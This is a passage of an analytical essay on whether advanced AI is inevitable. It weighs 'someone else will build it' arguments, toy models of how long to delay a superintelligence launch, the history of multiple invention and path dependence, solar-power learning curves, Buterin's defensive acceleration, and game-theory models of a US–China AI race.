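### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Heisenberg comforted Hahn by saying that somebody else would have discovered fission, and people who build dangerous technology still make a similar argument. They may mean it as an excuse or as a claim about consequences, and it is much weaker as an excuse.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if he wavers. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones couldn't have avoided the act, but he still seems responsible for it.

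Philosophers dispute the example, partly because Jones could at least have started to waver. But an engineer has less of an excuse than Jones, because nobody is waiting to force her to build anything. If she resigns, someone else will do the work, which may guarantee the result but not her part in it. Similarly, most people would blame a burglar even if another burglar had been on his way to the same house.

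The claim about consequences can be true. If an engineer resigns on Friday and an equally good one replaces her on Monday, her resignation may change almost nothing. If the replacement is slightly worse, or takes six months to find, the project is delayed a little, and even a small delay can matter when a technology affects billions of people. She would also have to consider what else she could do with her time.

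However, a group may be able to prevent what none of its members could prevent alone. Suppose ten soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner, and any one of the bullets would have killed him. Each soldier can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died without his shot. But if all ten had refused, the prisoner might have lived. Similarly, each engineer at the leading AI companies might be replaceable even though all of them together are not.

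Founders of AI companies sometimes say that it is better for them to build AI than for somebody less careful to. This can be true only if the result depends on who builds it. A founder who says this can still believe that AI is bound to arrive, but not that it will take the same form whoever builds it. The founder is also partly responsible for the form it takes.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, made a related point about civilisations in his reply to the Mechanize essay. He accepted that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now, but he thought it was becoming more of one, and that a civilisation able to act on purpose could choose its path through the tech tree. He expected a race between people building tools for coordination and AI that strengthens humans, and people building technology that makes human labour worthless.

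Kulveit's point is a good objection to forecasts that extend the past, because they assume that groups will keep making decisions as badly as they used to. When Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, no organisation could have given it to everyone who needed it. By the 1970s the World Health Organization could run a worldwide campaign with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union, and in 1980 it declared the disease eradicated. Cooperation can also get worse, as it did when the League of Nations fell apart in the 1930s. The objection therefore refutes a claim of certainty, but anyone planning to delay AI would need better evidence that the coordination will be there in time.

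### What a ten-year delay would buy

Suppose people did have that much control over the date. Assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is certain to arrive eventually. If it arrives today there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone, and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth of its current value each year. After ten years the risk is

10% × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5%

So a ten-year delay removes about two thirds of the danger, even though it does not stop the technology. With 8.3 billion people alive, reducing the risk by 6.5 percentage points would save more than 500 million lives on average.

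But people would die during the wait, and a successful superintelligence might have saved them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. To give speed its best case, assume that a successful superintelligence would end all these deaths at once. The expected deaths among people alive today are then roughly as follows:

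| Delay | Deaths while waiting | Expected deaths from AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 830 million | 830 million |
| 4 years | 250 million | 530 million | 780 million |
| 10 years | 620 million | 270 million | 890 million |

On these assumptions, a ten-year delay is slightly worse than no delay, and a delay of about four years is better than either. The first year of waiting lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, which is worth about 83 million lives, and loses at most 62 million. Each later year loses about as many lives but lowers the risk by less than the year before.

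The result changes if AI would prevent fewer deaths. If it prevented only half of them, launching today would mean about 280 million more deaths over the next ten years, and the ten-year delay would be clearly better. Slow development of the cures matters less, because a ten-year delay still postpones them by ten years.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, reached a conclusion more favourable to speed. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, then launching increases life expectancy when

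(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This is a striking number, but it doesn't bear on a choice between launching now and launching later.

Bostrom also has a model of that choice. Waiting makes sense as long as the fall in AI risk outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime. His assumptions imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

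where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it succeeds, and r is the rate at which the AI risk shrinks, about 0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year. At that speed, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommend launching immediately if the risk starts at 5%, waiting eight months if it starts at 20%, and waiting 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. The formula gives a threshold of 18.6%, so a starting risk of 10% would also mean launching immediately.

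The four-year answer and Bostrom's answer differ mainly because they use different annual death rates. Bostrom's rate is 2.5%, which follows if people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying every year. That would mean over 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, which is about 170,000 a day. The real rate is about 0.75%, because much of the world's population is young. Bostrom's rate becomes more reasonable over several decades, as today's young people grow old, but it greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a delay of a few years. With a death rate of 0.75%, his formula gives a threshold of 6%, and the best delay is nearly five years.

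Other assumptions matter just as much. Here are the best delays from the same formula when the risk starts at 10%:

| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 0.75% of people die each year and AI risk falls by a tenth each year | 4.8 years |
| The same, but 2.5% of people die each year | None |
| The same as the first row, but AI risk falls by only a hundredth each year | None |
| The same as the first row, but AI risk halves each year | 3.4 years |
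| The same as the first row, but successful AI only halves the death rate | 10.5 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. Bostrom thinks safety research will be fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing before releasing it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and the best pause lasts about nine months. This approach depends on someone being able to enforce a pause when the system is most valuable, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

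He also counts only people who are alive now, and leaves future generations for later work. That choice probably matters more than all the others. In 2003 he calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, removing 6.5 points would easily justify a ten-year delay. Some philosophers reject the standard because they don't think never being born harms anyone.

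Even among people alive today, the effect of delaying an AI launch varies widely around the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay that lowers AI risk by one percentage point is clearly good for her. A 75-year-old with a 3% chance of dying in the next year would do better if the launch went ahead. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reports a similar conflict between private and public interests. In its model, risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

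The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. Many people care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The demand is reasonable, though older people, who could die before the technology arrives, might also want a vote on whether to delay it.

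## Whether inventions come in a fixed order

In their essay for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues use history to argue that a technology's launch date depends almost entirely on when the technology becomes possible. If it depended only on that, voting on the date would be pointless. They say that people discover the tech tree rather than design it. As evidence, they note that separate inventors often make the same thing at about the same time, and that societies with no contact with each other end up with similar technologies.

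In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone, and the designs were almost identical. Barnett and his coauthors see the same pattern in AI. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

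Barnett and his coauthors' main example of convergence is Mexico. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated and terraced fields, cities with street grids, dyed cotton cloth, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and his coauthors infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Even a fixed tech tree would not establish their forecast that AI will replace human workers, because that also depends on costs and competition. A machine can, in principle, do any task that a person can. They accept that AI will assist people in the short run, but think full automation will be far more competitive in the end. A vacuum helps a cleaner work faster, but every room still needs a person, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

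### Counting multiple discoveries

In their 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, photography and the theory of natural selection. They suggested that once people had boats and steam engines, the steamboat was bound to follow.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, and he concluded that they were "in principle the dominant pattern" in science, a line Barnett and colleagues quote. Merton thought it was the discoveries made only once that needed explaining. He argued that other scientists had often been close behind and gave up when they saw that somebody had already published.

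In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's figures with a game of chance. Imagine a tree with 1,000 ripe apples, and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The number of apples that exactly *k* people reach for is about 1,000/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is about 2.718. Merton's counts look fairly similar:

| People reaching for the same apple | Apples expected by chance | Merton's discoveries |
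|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

Merton's counts of multiple discoveries closely match what chance would produce in Price's apple-picking game, except that Merton found more discoveries with six or more discoverers. Some discoveries were probably much easier to make, or attracted many more people. But in Price's game more than a third of the apples stay on the tree, even though at least two people reach for 264 of them. Multiple discoveries can therefore be very common even when people miss a large share of the discoveries they could have made.

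Historians can't fill in the top row of the table, because a list of inventions leaves out everything that nobody invented. This selection bias affects any argument that starts from successful inventions and looks back at how soon they followed their prerequisites. Merton's point about scientists who gave up suggests that there were more multiple discoveries than the lists show, but we can't infer from it how many possible inventions nobody attempted.

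If each of the 1,000 people reaches into the tree three times, only about 50 apples remain untouched. If only 100 people do this, about 740 remain. Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that people tend to find what many of them are looking for, which supports the claim that popular technologies will arrive. But how soon they arrive depends on how many people are looking, which governments and companies influence when they set research budgets.

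### What the famous pairs show

Aluminium is a good example of a fixed order. Chemists had produced small amounts by electrolysis in 1854, but the batteries they used made the process far too expensive. Hall and Héroult succeeded after dynamos had made electricity much cheaper. They also shared a starting point in the work of the French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville, who had been making aluminium by a costlier chemical method since the 1850s. Because the two men knew much the same chemistry and had access to much the same equipment, it is less surprising that they found the same answer than if two isolated cultures had done so.

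The jet engine fits the argument less well. Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930, but the British Air Ministry showed little interest, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee. Von Ohain had the backing of Ernst Heinkel, an aircraft manufacturer, and his engine flew in August 1939, nearly two years before Whittle's. Whittle might have struggled in 1930 to find metals that could stand the heat, but his early lack of money almost certainly delayed him. A few years mattered a great deal to an air force in the 1930s.

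Bell and Gray were already competing to send several telegraph messages down one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted, before they filed for the telephone. A German teacher, Philipp Reis, had demonstrated a device in 1861 that carried music and, less reliably, speech. Something close to a telephone had therefore been possible for about 15 years, and it isn't very surprising that two rivals filed at nearly the same time.

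The prerequisites for an invention can also go unused for centuries. The French doctor René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816 by rolling sheets of paper into a tube and holding it against a patient's chest, although Europe had had both paper and doctors for hundreds of years. If someone had made the same tube in 1516, it would now look like one more invention that appeared soon after it became possible.

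People's choices helped make the two-year gap before GPT-4 short. The computing power existed partly because people had spent decades buying graphics chips to play video games. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT although, according to Drago, most people there did not expect it to succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, but even a difference of five years would mean that available computing power did not determine the date.

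### How much order a tech tree imposes

A tech tree rules out many orders of invention but does not determine a single one. Suppose there are ten inventions in two separate chains of five, and each invention requires the one before it in its chain. These requirements reduce the number of possible orders from about 3.6 million to 252. If one chain ends in a weapon and the other in a defence against it, people will care very much which of those orders occurs.

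Barnett's own example includes two inventions that appeared in opposite orders in different places. People in the Old World smelted copper thousands of years before anyone wrote a zero, while people in Mesoamerica used zero in their calendars several centuries before they worked metal. Neither requires the other, so either can come first.

The comparison also provides less independent evidence than it seems to. The Spanish got zero from India through Arabic mathematicians, and they learned much of their irrigation from Muslim farmers. Europe, Asia and North Africa had exchanged ideas for thousands of years, so Barnett and his coauthors are in effect comparing two large regions. The similarity is still striking, since both regions developed cities, intensive farming and tax collectors.

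Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. They had suitable roads, including a Maya causeway more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of horses and oxen. Drago disagrees because people can push carts themselves and the Incas had llamas, which can pull light carts.

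His argument has some force, though carts were probably less useful in Mexico than he implies, because the Aztec capital stood in a lake and canoes carried much of its cargo. Wheelbarrows are also less obvious than they seem. Europeans had wheels for more than 4,000 years before wheelbarrows became common, apparently around the thirteenth century. But that delay is evidence against the idea that people quickly invent whatever becomes possible.

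Drago argues that if the wheel would have helped, then either civilisations can choose what to pursue or they don't always invent the best technology for a problem. Barnett and colleagues could answer that they expect convergence only between societies with similar problems and constraints. That is reasonable, but it requires identifying the constraints before looking at what a society invented, because otherwise every failure to converge will look like a difference in constraints.

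Other societies solved the same problem in different ways. The Incas governed perhaps ten million people without writing in the usual sense, keeping records on knotted cords. Drago adds that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state. He thinks they faced less of the competition that produces states and found other ways to coordinate.

Techniques can also disappear. In the second century BC, the Greeks built a geared machine that tracked the movements of heavenly bodies, and Drago says machines of similar complexity did not appear again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost Roman concrete for even longer. People eventually recovered both, which fits the claim that a useful technology will arrive in the end, though a 1,500-year interruption is longer than most people have in mind when they call something inevitable.

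### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom stated the arrival claim more carefully in 2009 as the "technological completion conjecture". He suggested that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean by air, rather than particular machines, such as the Boeing 747. Bostrom does not say when or in what order people will obtain these capabilities.

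The conjecture can seem trivially true, because something with a chance of happening every year should happen eventually. If the chance is 10% a year, the odds that it still hasn't happened after 50 years are only about 0.5%. But that assumes the chance never shrinks. Suppose it starts at 10% and then halves every year, because a treaty becomes harder to break and researchers move to other fields. The probability that the technology never arrives is then

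(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 81%

An endless future doesn't guarantee that people will build everything they could. They have to keep trying, or at least keep returning to each problem.

Drago complains that nobody could refute the Mechanize thesis, because its defenders can say that a technology that hasn't appeared will appear later, or that one people turned down did not offer a decisive advantage. He is right about claims with no date, and Barnett and colleagues give no date for the automation of virtually all jobs. Someone could test a more precise version by listing technologies that have just become possible, predicting how much advantage each will bring, and checking in 20 years which exist.

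### How accidents settle the form

Barnett and colleagues compare inventions to eyes. Vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, evolved eyes separately, and both have a cornea, lens, iris and retina. But in vertebrates the nerve fibres lie in front of the light-detecting cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. Vertebrates inherited this arrangement from early ancestors and have never lost it. Octopuses have their fibres behind the light-detecting cells, so they have no blind spot. Drago adds that spiders do perfectly well with eight eyes.

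Early and sometimes accidental events similarly influence which technologies people use long afterwards, an effect economists call path dependence. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example. Typists learned the layout on the most common typewriters, and offices bought machines that their typists could already use. David believed that a layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 was faster but came too late to replace QWERTY.

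Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this account in 1990. They found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from badly designed tests, and that Dvorak may have been involved in some of them. If they are right, QWERTY is not clearly inferior, but it is still only one of several workable layouts, and typists in France use a different one.

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can happen even when everyone makes sensible choices. Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and a buyer's favourite is worth 5 points more to them than its rival. Each earlier purchase of a technology also adds 1 point to its value, because more people can repair it or share files with it. Someone who prefers B will nevertheless buy A when

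earlier buyers of A − earlier buyers of B > 5

Once A or B is six purchases ahead, everyone buys that technology from then on. Until then the lead rises and falls like the score in a coin-tossing contest, so one of them is certain to get six ahead eventually, after an average of 36 buyers. A and B start with equal chances, but if A gets four ahead by luck, its chance of winning rises to 83%.

In this model, nobody can predict the winner by examining the two technologies, and early intervention is cheap. A government could make B win by buying its first six units, but once a thousand people had bought A, it would have to do far more. The US Navy did something like this for nuclear power in the 1950s when it chose water-cooled reactors for its submarines. American companies adapted them for power stations, and most of the world's reactors are now of this type, although Britain and Canada developed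 alternatives.

Path dependence better supports the claim that a technology could have taken a different form than the claim that it might never have arrived. Someone in 1870 could not have used Arthur's model to argue that typewriters would never be sold. Some technologies also have such a large natural advantage that no early lead could keep a rival in use. Jet airliners displaced propeller-driven ones on long routes even though airlines had decades of experience with propellers.

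### Determinists who still want to steer

Someone can believe that technology largely determines how people live and still reject Mechanize's conclusion. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist argues that farming methods alone can transform a society. Rice needs irrigation that many families run together, while a single family can manage a wheat farm. Physical strength matters more when using a plough than a hoe, and the writer thinks ploughs made societies more patriarchal.

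The writer responds to Mechanize's image of a stream by pointing out that a lot of water isn't in the ocean, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The Amish still live without much of modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. These examples show that people can resist a trend for a long time, though a few hundred thousand Amish do little to slow technological change in the rest of the United States.

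The essay's better example is the British Empire, which the writer thinks was always going to break up because it cost too much to run from such a small country. But America fought a war for its independence, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and the partition of India killed hundreds of thousands of people and displaced millions. Someone who had predicted only that the colonies would become independent would have been right but missed nearly everything that mattered to the people living through it.

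The same writer fears AI because of determinism. If technology determines how governments behave, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work may have little reason to treat them well. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett himself put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. He hopes that investments and redistribution would then support people. The form of the technology and who owns it therefore matter at least as much as whether it arrives.

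### Choosing what comes first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002, several years before his completion conjecture. The two ideas are compatible, because people who can't permanently prevent a dangerous technology may still be able to develop protection against it first. This requires only some freedom over the order and timing of inventions.

Drago's example is computer security. Nobody could defend the internet before it existed, but no law of nature requires tools for breaking into computers to come before tools for protecting them. The timing of a safety invention can also vary by decades. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, more than 70 years after Karl Benz patented his motor car. A belt needs only strong webbing, a buckle and something to bolt them to, so manufacturers could have fitted one much earlier.

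Many technologies are harder to separate into defensive and offensive ones. A program that finds flaws in software helps engineers fix them and criminals exploit them. Engineers have the advantage only if they get the program first and can deliver repairs quickly. Governments and companies that try to favour defence therefore have to think about who gets access, as well as what to invent.

Public money can change when a technology develops. Drago cites the Apollo programme, which pursued a goal for which there was no market demand. In 1963 the programme bought more than half of the integrated circuits made in the United States, when they were still too expensive for most customers. This gave manufacturers a reason to build factories and improve their methods years before computer companies would have paid for that work.

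### Solar power

Solar power is the best evidence that people can deliberately speed up a technology's development. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades the cells were useful mainly on satellites and in remote places. The price of solar panels fell more than 99%, from about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 to about $0.38 in 2019, in 2019 dollars.

The price fell by about a fifth each time the total amount of solar capacity ever installed doubled. As a formula,

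C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^−0.32

where C is the price after total capacity has grown from N₀ to N, and C₀ is the price at the start. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, cut the price by about 90%. If the relationship is causal, cheap solar power did not simply become available on a certain date. Somebody had to buy a great many expensive panels first.

Governments paid for many solar panels. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed new solar producers about €0.51 per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the market price of electricity. German demand then encouraged Chinese companies to build much larger factories. According to the investment bank Lazard, the average cost before subsidies of electricity from a new large American solar plant fell from $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009 to $40 in 2019, while electricity from new coal plants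 stayed at around $110.

Some of this would have happened anyway, since solar companies could borrow methods from chipmakers and research would have continued. In 2018, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that policies to expand the market caused about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. If that is roughly right, the world would probably still have got cheap solar power without those policies, but much later and after burning more coal.

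Renewable energy supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, not close to half, as Drago says. More than two fifths of that third came from dams, many of them decades old. He may have been thinking of generating capacity, of which renewables made up nearly half. But his main point doesn't depend on the figure. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because there were good substitutes. Solar power shows that governments can help create a substitute where none is yet competitive.

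### AI that assists workers

Drago wants to do the same for AI that helps people with their work instead of replacing them. He suggests personal models that learn one user's knowledge and act only for that user, cheap models that small businesses can run themselves, and powerful systems for narrow problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing personal models, so he has a commercial interest in this approach, as Barnett and his coauthors do in automation.

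He thinks assistive AI could improve faster than its rival because it has more customers. A company selling to millions of individuals gets feedback sooner than one selling to a few large employers, and the product might follow a learning curve as solar panels did. He also argues that very few researchers can advance the frontier, so their choices have unusual influence. Meta reportedly offered one of them $1 billion, was turned down, and had to raise the offer to about $1.5 billion.

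A weakness of the comparison with solar power is that money spent on solar panels does little to improve coal plants, while the same language model can assist a programmer or replace her. If millions of people pay for AI assistants, they also fund the research that makes autonomous agents better. When Drago wrote, he could still describe agents as "stumbling", but by late 2026 they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

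Chess is a discouraging precedent for people who work alongside machines. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If the same thing happens in accounting or medicine, customers may see no reason to pay for a human partner.

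But employers' choices between people and machines depend on taxes and regulation as well as ability. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25%, and software and equipment at about 5%. If a worker and a program cost the same before tax and do the job equally well, the tax system favours the program. A government could reverse that. It could also require a person to make certain decisions, as courts do when they insist on a human judge. Such rules might not last if machines became far cheaper than people, but they could preserve many jobs where the difference in cost is small, or where customers want to deal with a person.

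### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has turned differential development into a broader programme. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) praised technology for greatly increasing life expectancy and warned that delaying it by even ten years can do great harm. But he argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that maximising profit will not automatically produce the right direction. He calls his alternative defensive acceleration, or d/acc, where the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential".

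Defensive acceleration (d/acc) aims to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help people do harm, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, the Chinese translation of a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) says he wants a defence more like democratic Switzerland than like a feudal lord's castle. As signs of progress he lists open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. He also mentions government IDs that use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else.

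Clean air is a particularly good case for d/acc, because a filter that removes viruses is very hard to use as a weapon. It also works against natural epidemics, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. Vaccines are less clear-cut, since some of the research behind them could help someone make a virus more dangerous. AI is harder still, and Buterin's approach to it depends partly on how quickly a small lead grows.

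He explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the balance of power stays the same. A company that starts 10% ahead remains 10% ahead. But if growth speeds up as an AI becomes more capable, a slightly stronger competitor pulls away. Suppose each AI grows at a rate equal to the square of its current strength. If two start at 1.1 and 1, then after 0.9 units of time they have reached

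1.1 / (1 − 1.1 × 0.9) = 110 and 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. Nobody knows whether AI progress will follow such a curve. If it does, speeding everything up equally will concentrate power, and only deliberate effort will keep it spread out.

### Buterin and Verdon in 2026

Buterin and Verdon debated each other in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode dated 25 March from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's venture capital firm. They mainly debated whether humans can steer acceleration.

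According to Coinlive, Buterin said he was not against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, but thought it would be safer for it to arrive in eight years than in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable. Although he wants people to direct technological development, he doubted whether humanity can really choose the eight-year path.

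According to Coinlive, the dangers he described included very powerful AI falling into the wrong hands. The one that kept him awake at night was permanent authoritarian rule. Past dictatorships had weak points, and people could sometimes escape them, but he feared that AI surveillance would close those gaps.

According to the second-hand account in *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon answered that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than rules or special technical safeguards can. The same article notes that training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make or afford. It presents this as a problem for Buterin, because software can distribute decisions but not chips. But it is equally a problem for Verdon, since a faster race favours whoever already has the most chips.

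Their disagreement is narrower than the podcast's question suggests. Verdon had told Hsu that the world is very steerable, and he favours open-source AI partly because he thinks it leads to a better future. In his 2024 debate with Leahy, he agreed that people should work on policy and better institutions but thought it was "far too early", according to a viewer's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. Both men think people can influence the form AI takes. They disagree about whether to start restricting it before a disaster occurs, and whether competition will protect people if nobody restricts it.

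Waiting for clearer evidence before regulating AI reduces the risk of targeting the wrong problem, but if AI behaves like the technologies in Arthur's model, waiting also lets one form of it build up a lead. By the time the evidence is clear, companies may have organised themselves around that form, and changing course will be much harder.

Buterin has since been more specific about the form he wants. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 5 December 2026) reports on an essay in which he opposed a plan for one supposedly safe company to gain a decisive lead, halt its rivals and share the benefits later. He prefers models that anyone can download, combined with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

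Downloadable models make a monopoly harder to maintain, but they also make it easier for people who would misuse powerful AI to get it, which was the other danger Buterin described in March. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so his plan depends on having the defences ready before the models become dangerous enough to require them.

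## Whether competition makes restraint impossible

The race argument doesn't depend on thermodynamics or a tech tree. If it is right, companies and countries might all prefer to go slower and still be unable to. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* applies it to countries, arguing that democracies have to lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules, and that America's main task is to avoid helping China catch up.

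The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed the argument into a theory he called military–economic adaptationism in his 2015 paper "On Technological Determinism". The theory holds that societies differ in the technologies they adopt and how they organise to use them. Economic and military competition favours the societies whose choices make them richer and stronger, and the rest copy them, fall behind or lose their independence. The survivors therefore end up on similar paths, whether or not anyone wanted that.

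Technology often spreads faster when states copy their rivals. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, and within 20 years Japan had a new government, a railway and a conscript army. Its leaders made these changes partly because they had seen what European navies were doing to China.

Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, above all at different scales. Someone who studies one laboratory for five years will see people arguing and choosing, while someone who compares civilisations over several centuries will see mostly the choices that prevailed. His mechanism also needs strong competition, because a society that nobody threatens can do without a useful technology for a long time.

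If Dafoe is right, it would be very surprising to find a world in 2200 where half the great powers had never adopted AI. But his theory leaves more room for choice about smaller-scale decisions, such as whether to delay AI by five years. Competition also favours technologies that help their owners, which may not include an AI that its owners can't control. Evolution removes harmful traits by killing the organisms that have them, a process that wouldn't protect anyone if the first AI failure were a global catastrophe. Finally, selection works best with many competitors, whereas two countries and a handful of companies lead in AI, few enough that they can watch one another and negotiate.

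### Two games

Game theory is a better tool for studying two rivals who can anticipate each other's choices. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to race towards advanced AI or hold back. In each cell of this table, the first number is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

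If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. They end up with 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what most people have in mind when they say that competition makes restraint impossible.

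Now suppose that racing is dangerous even for the winner, and that this cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A now does better by holding back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Joint restraint has become stable, since neither side gains by abandoning it. But a joint race is also stable, because a country that holds back alone still gets nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

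In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Two countries that would both be happy to hold back can therefore end up racing because each expects the other to race.

### Risk, verification and trust

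These payoffs help show what could move the United States and China from one game to the other. They can't show which game the two countries are playing, because the payoffs are invented.

Beliefs about risk can change these payoffs. Suppose a lone racer gets 4 if its AI works and nothing if the AI causes a disaster. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth 4 × (1 − risk), which falls below the 3 from holding back too once the risk exceeds 25%. A risk of 50% gives the 2 in the second table. Restraint depends on the risk that leaders believe in, and both sides have to believe it is high enough. If A puts the risk at 50% and B puts it at 10%, B expects 3.6 from racing alone and will race. A can work this out, so A will race too, even though A would have kept an agreement.

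Beliefs about the prize matter just as much. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks believe that whoever first reaches something like AGI will win by using it to gain a strategic advantage. If they are wrong, and the runner-up gets similar systems a few months later, the lone racer's payoff may be much closer to 3 than to 4. Repeated contests also make restraint easier, because each side can punish the other's racing by racing in the next round, but this doesn't work if winning one round settles the contest permanently.

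Verification can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing too. A cheat then gets 1 if caught and 4 otherwise, which averages

4 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 4 − 3*d*

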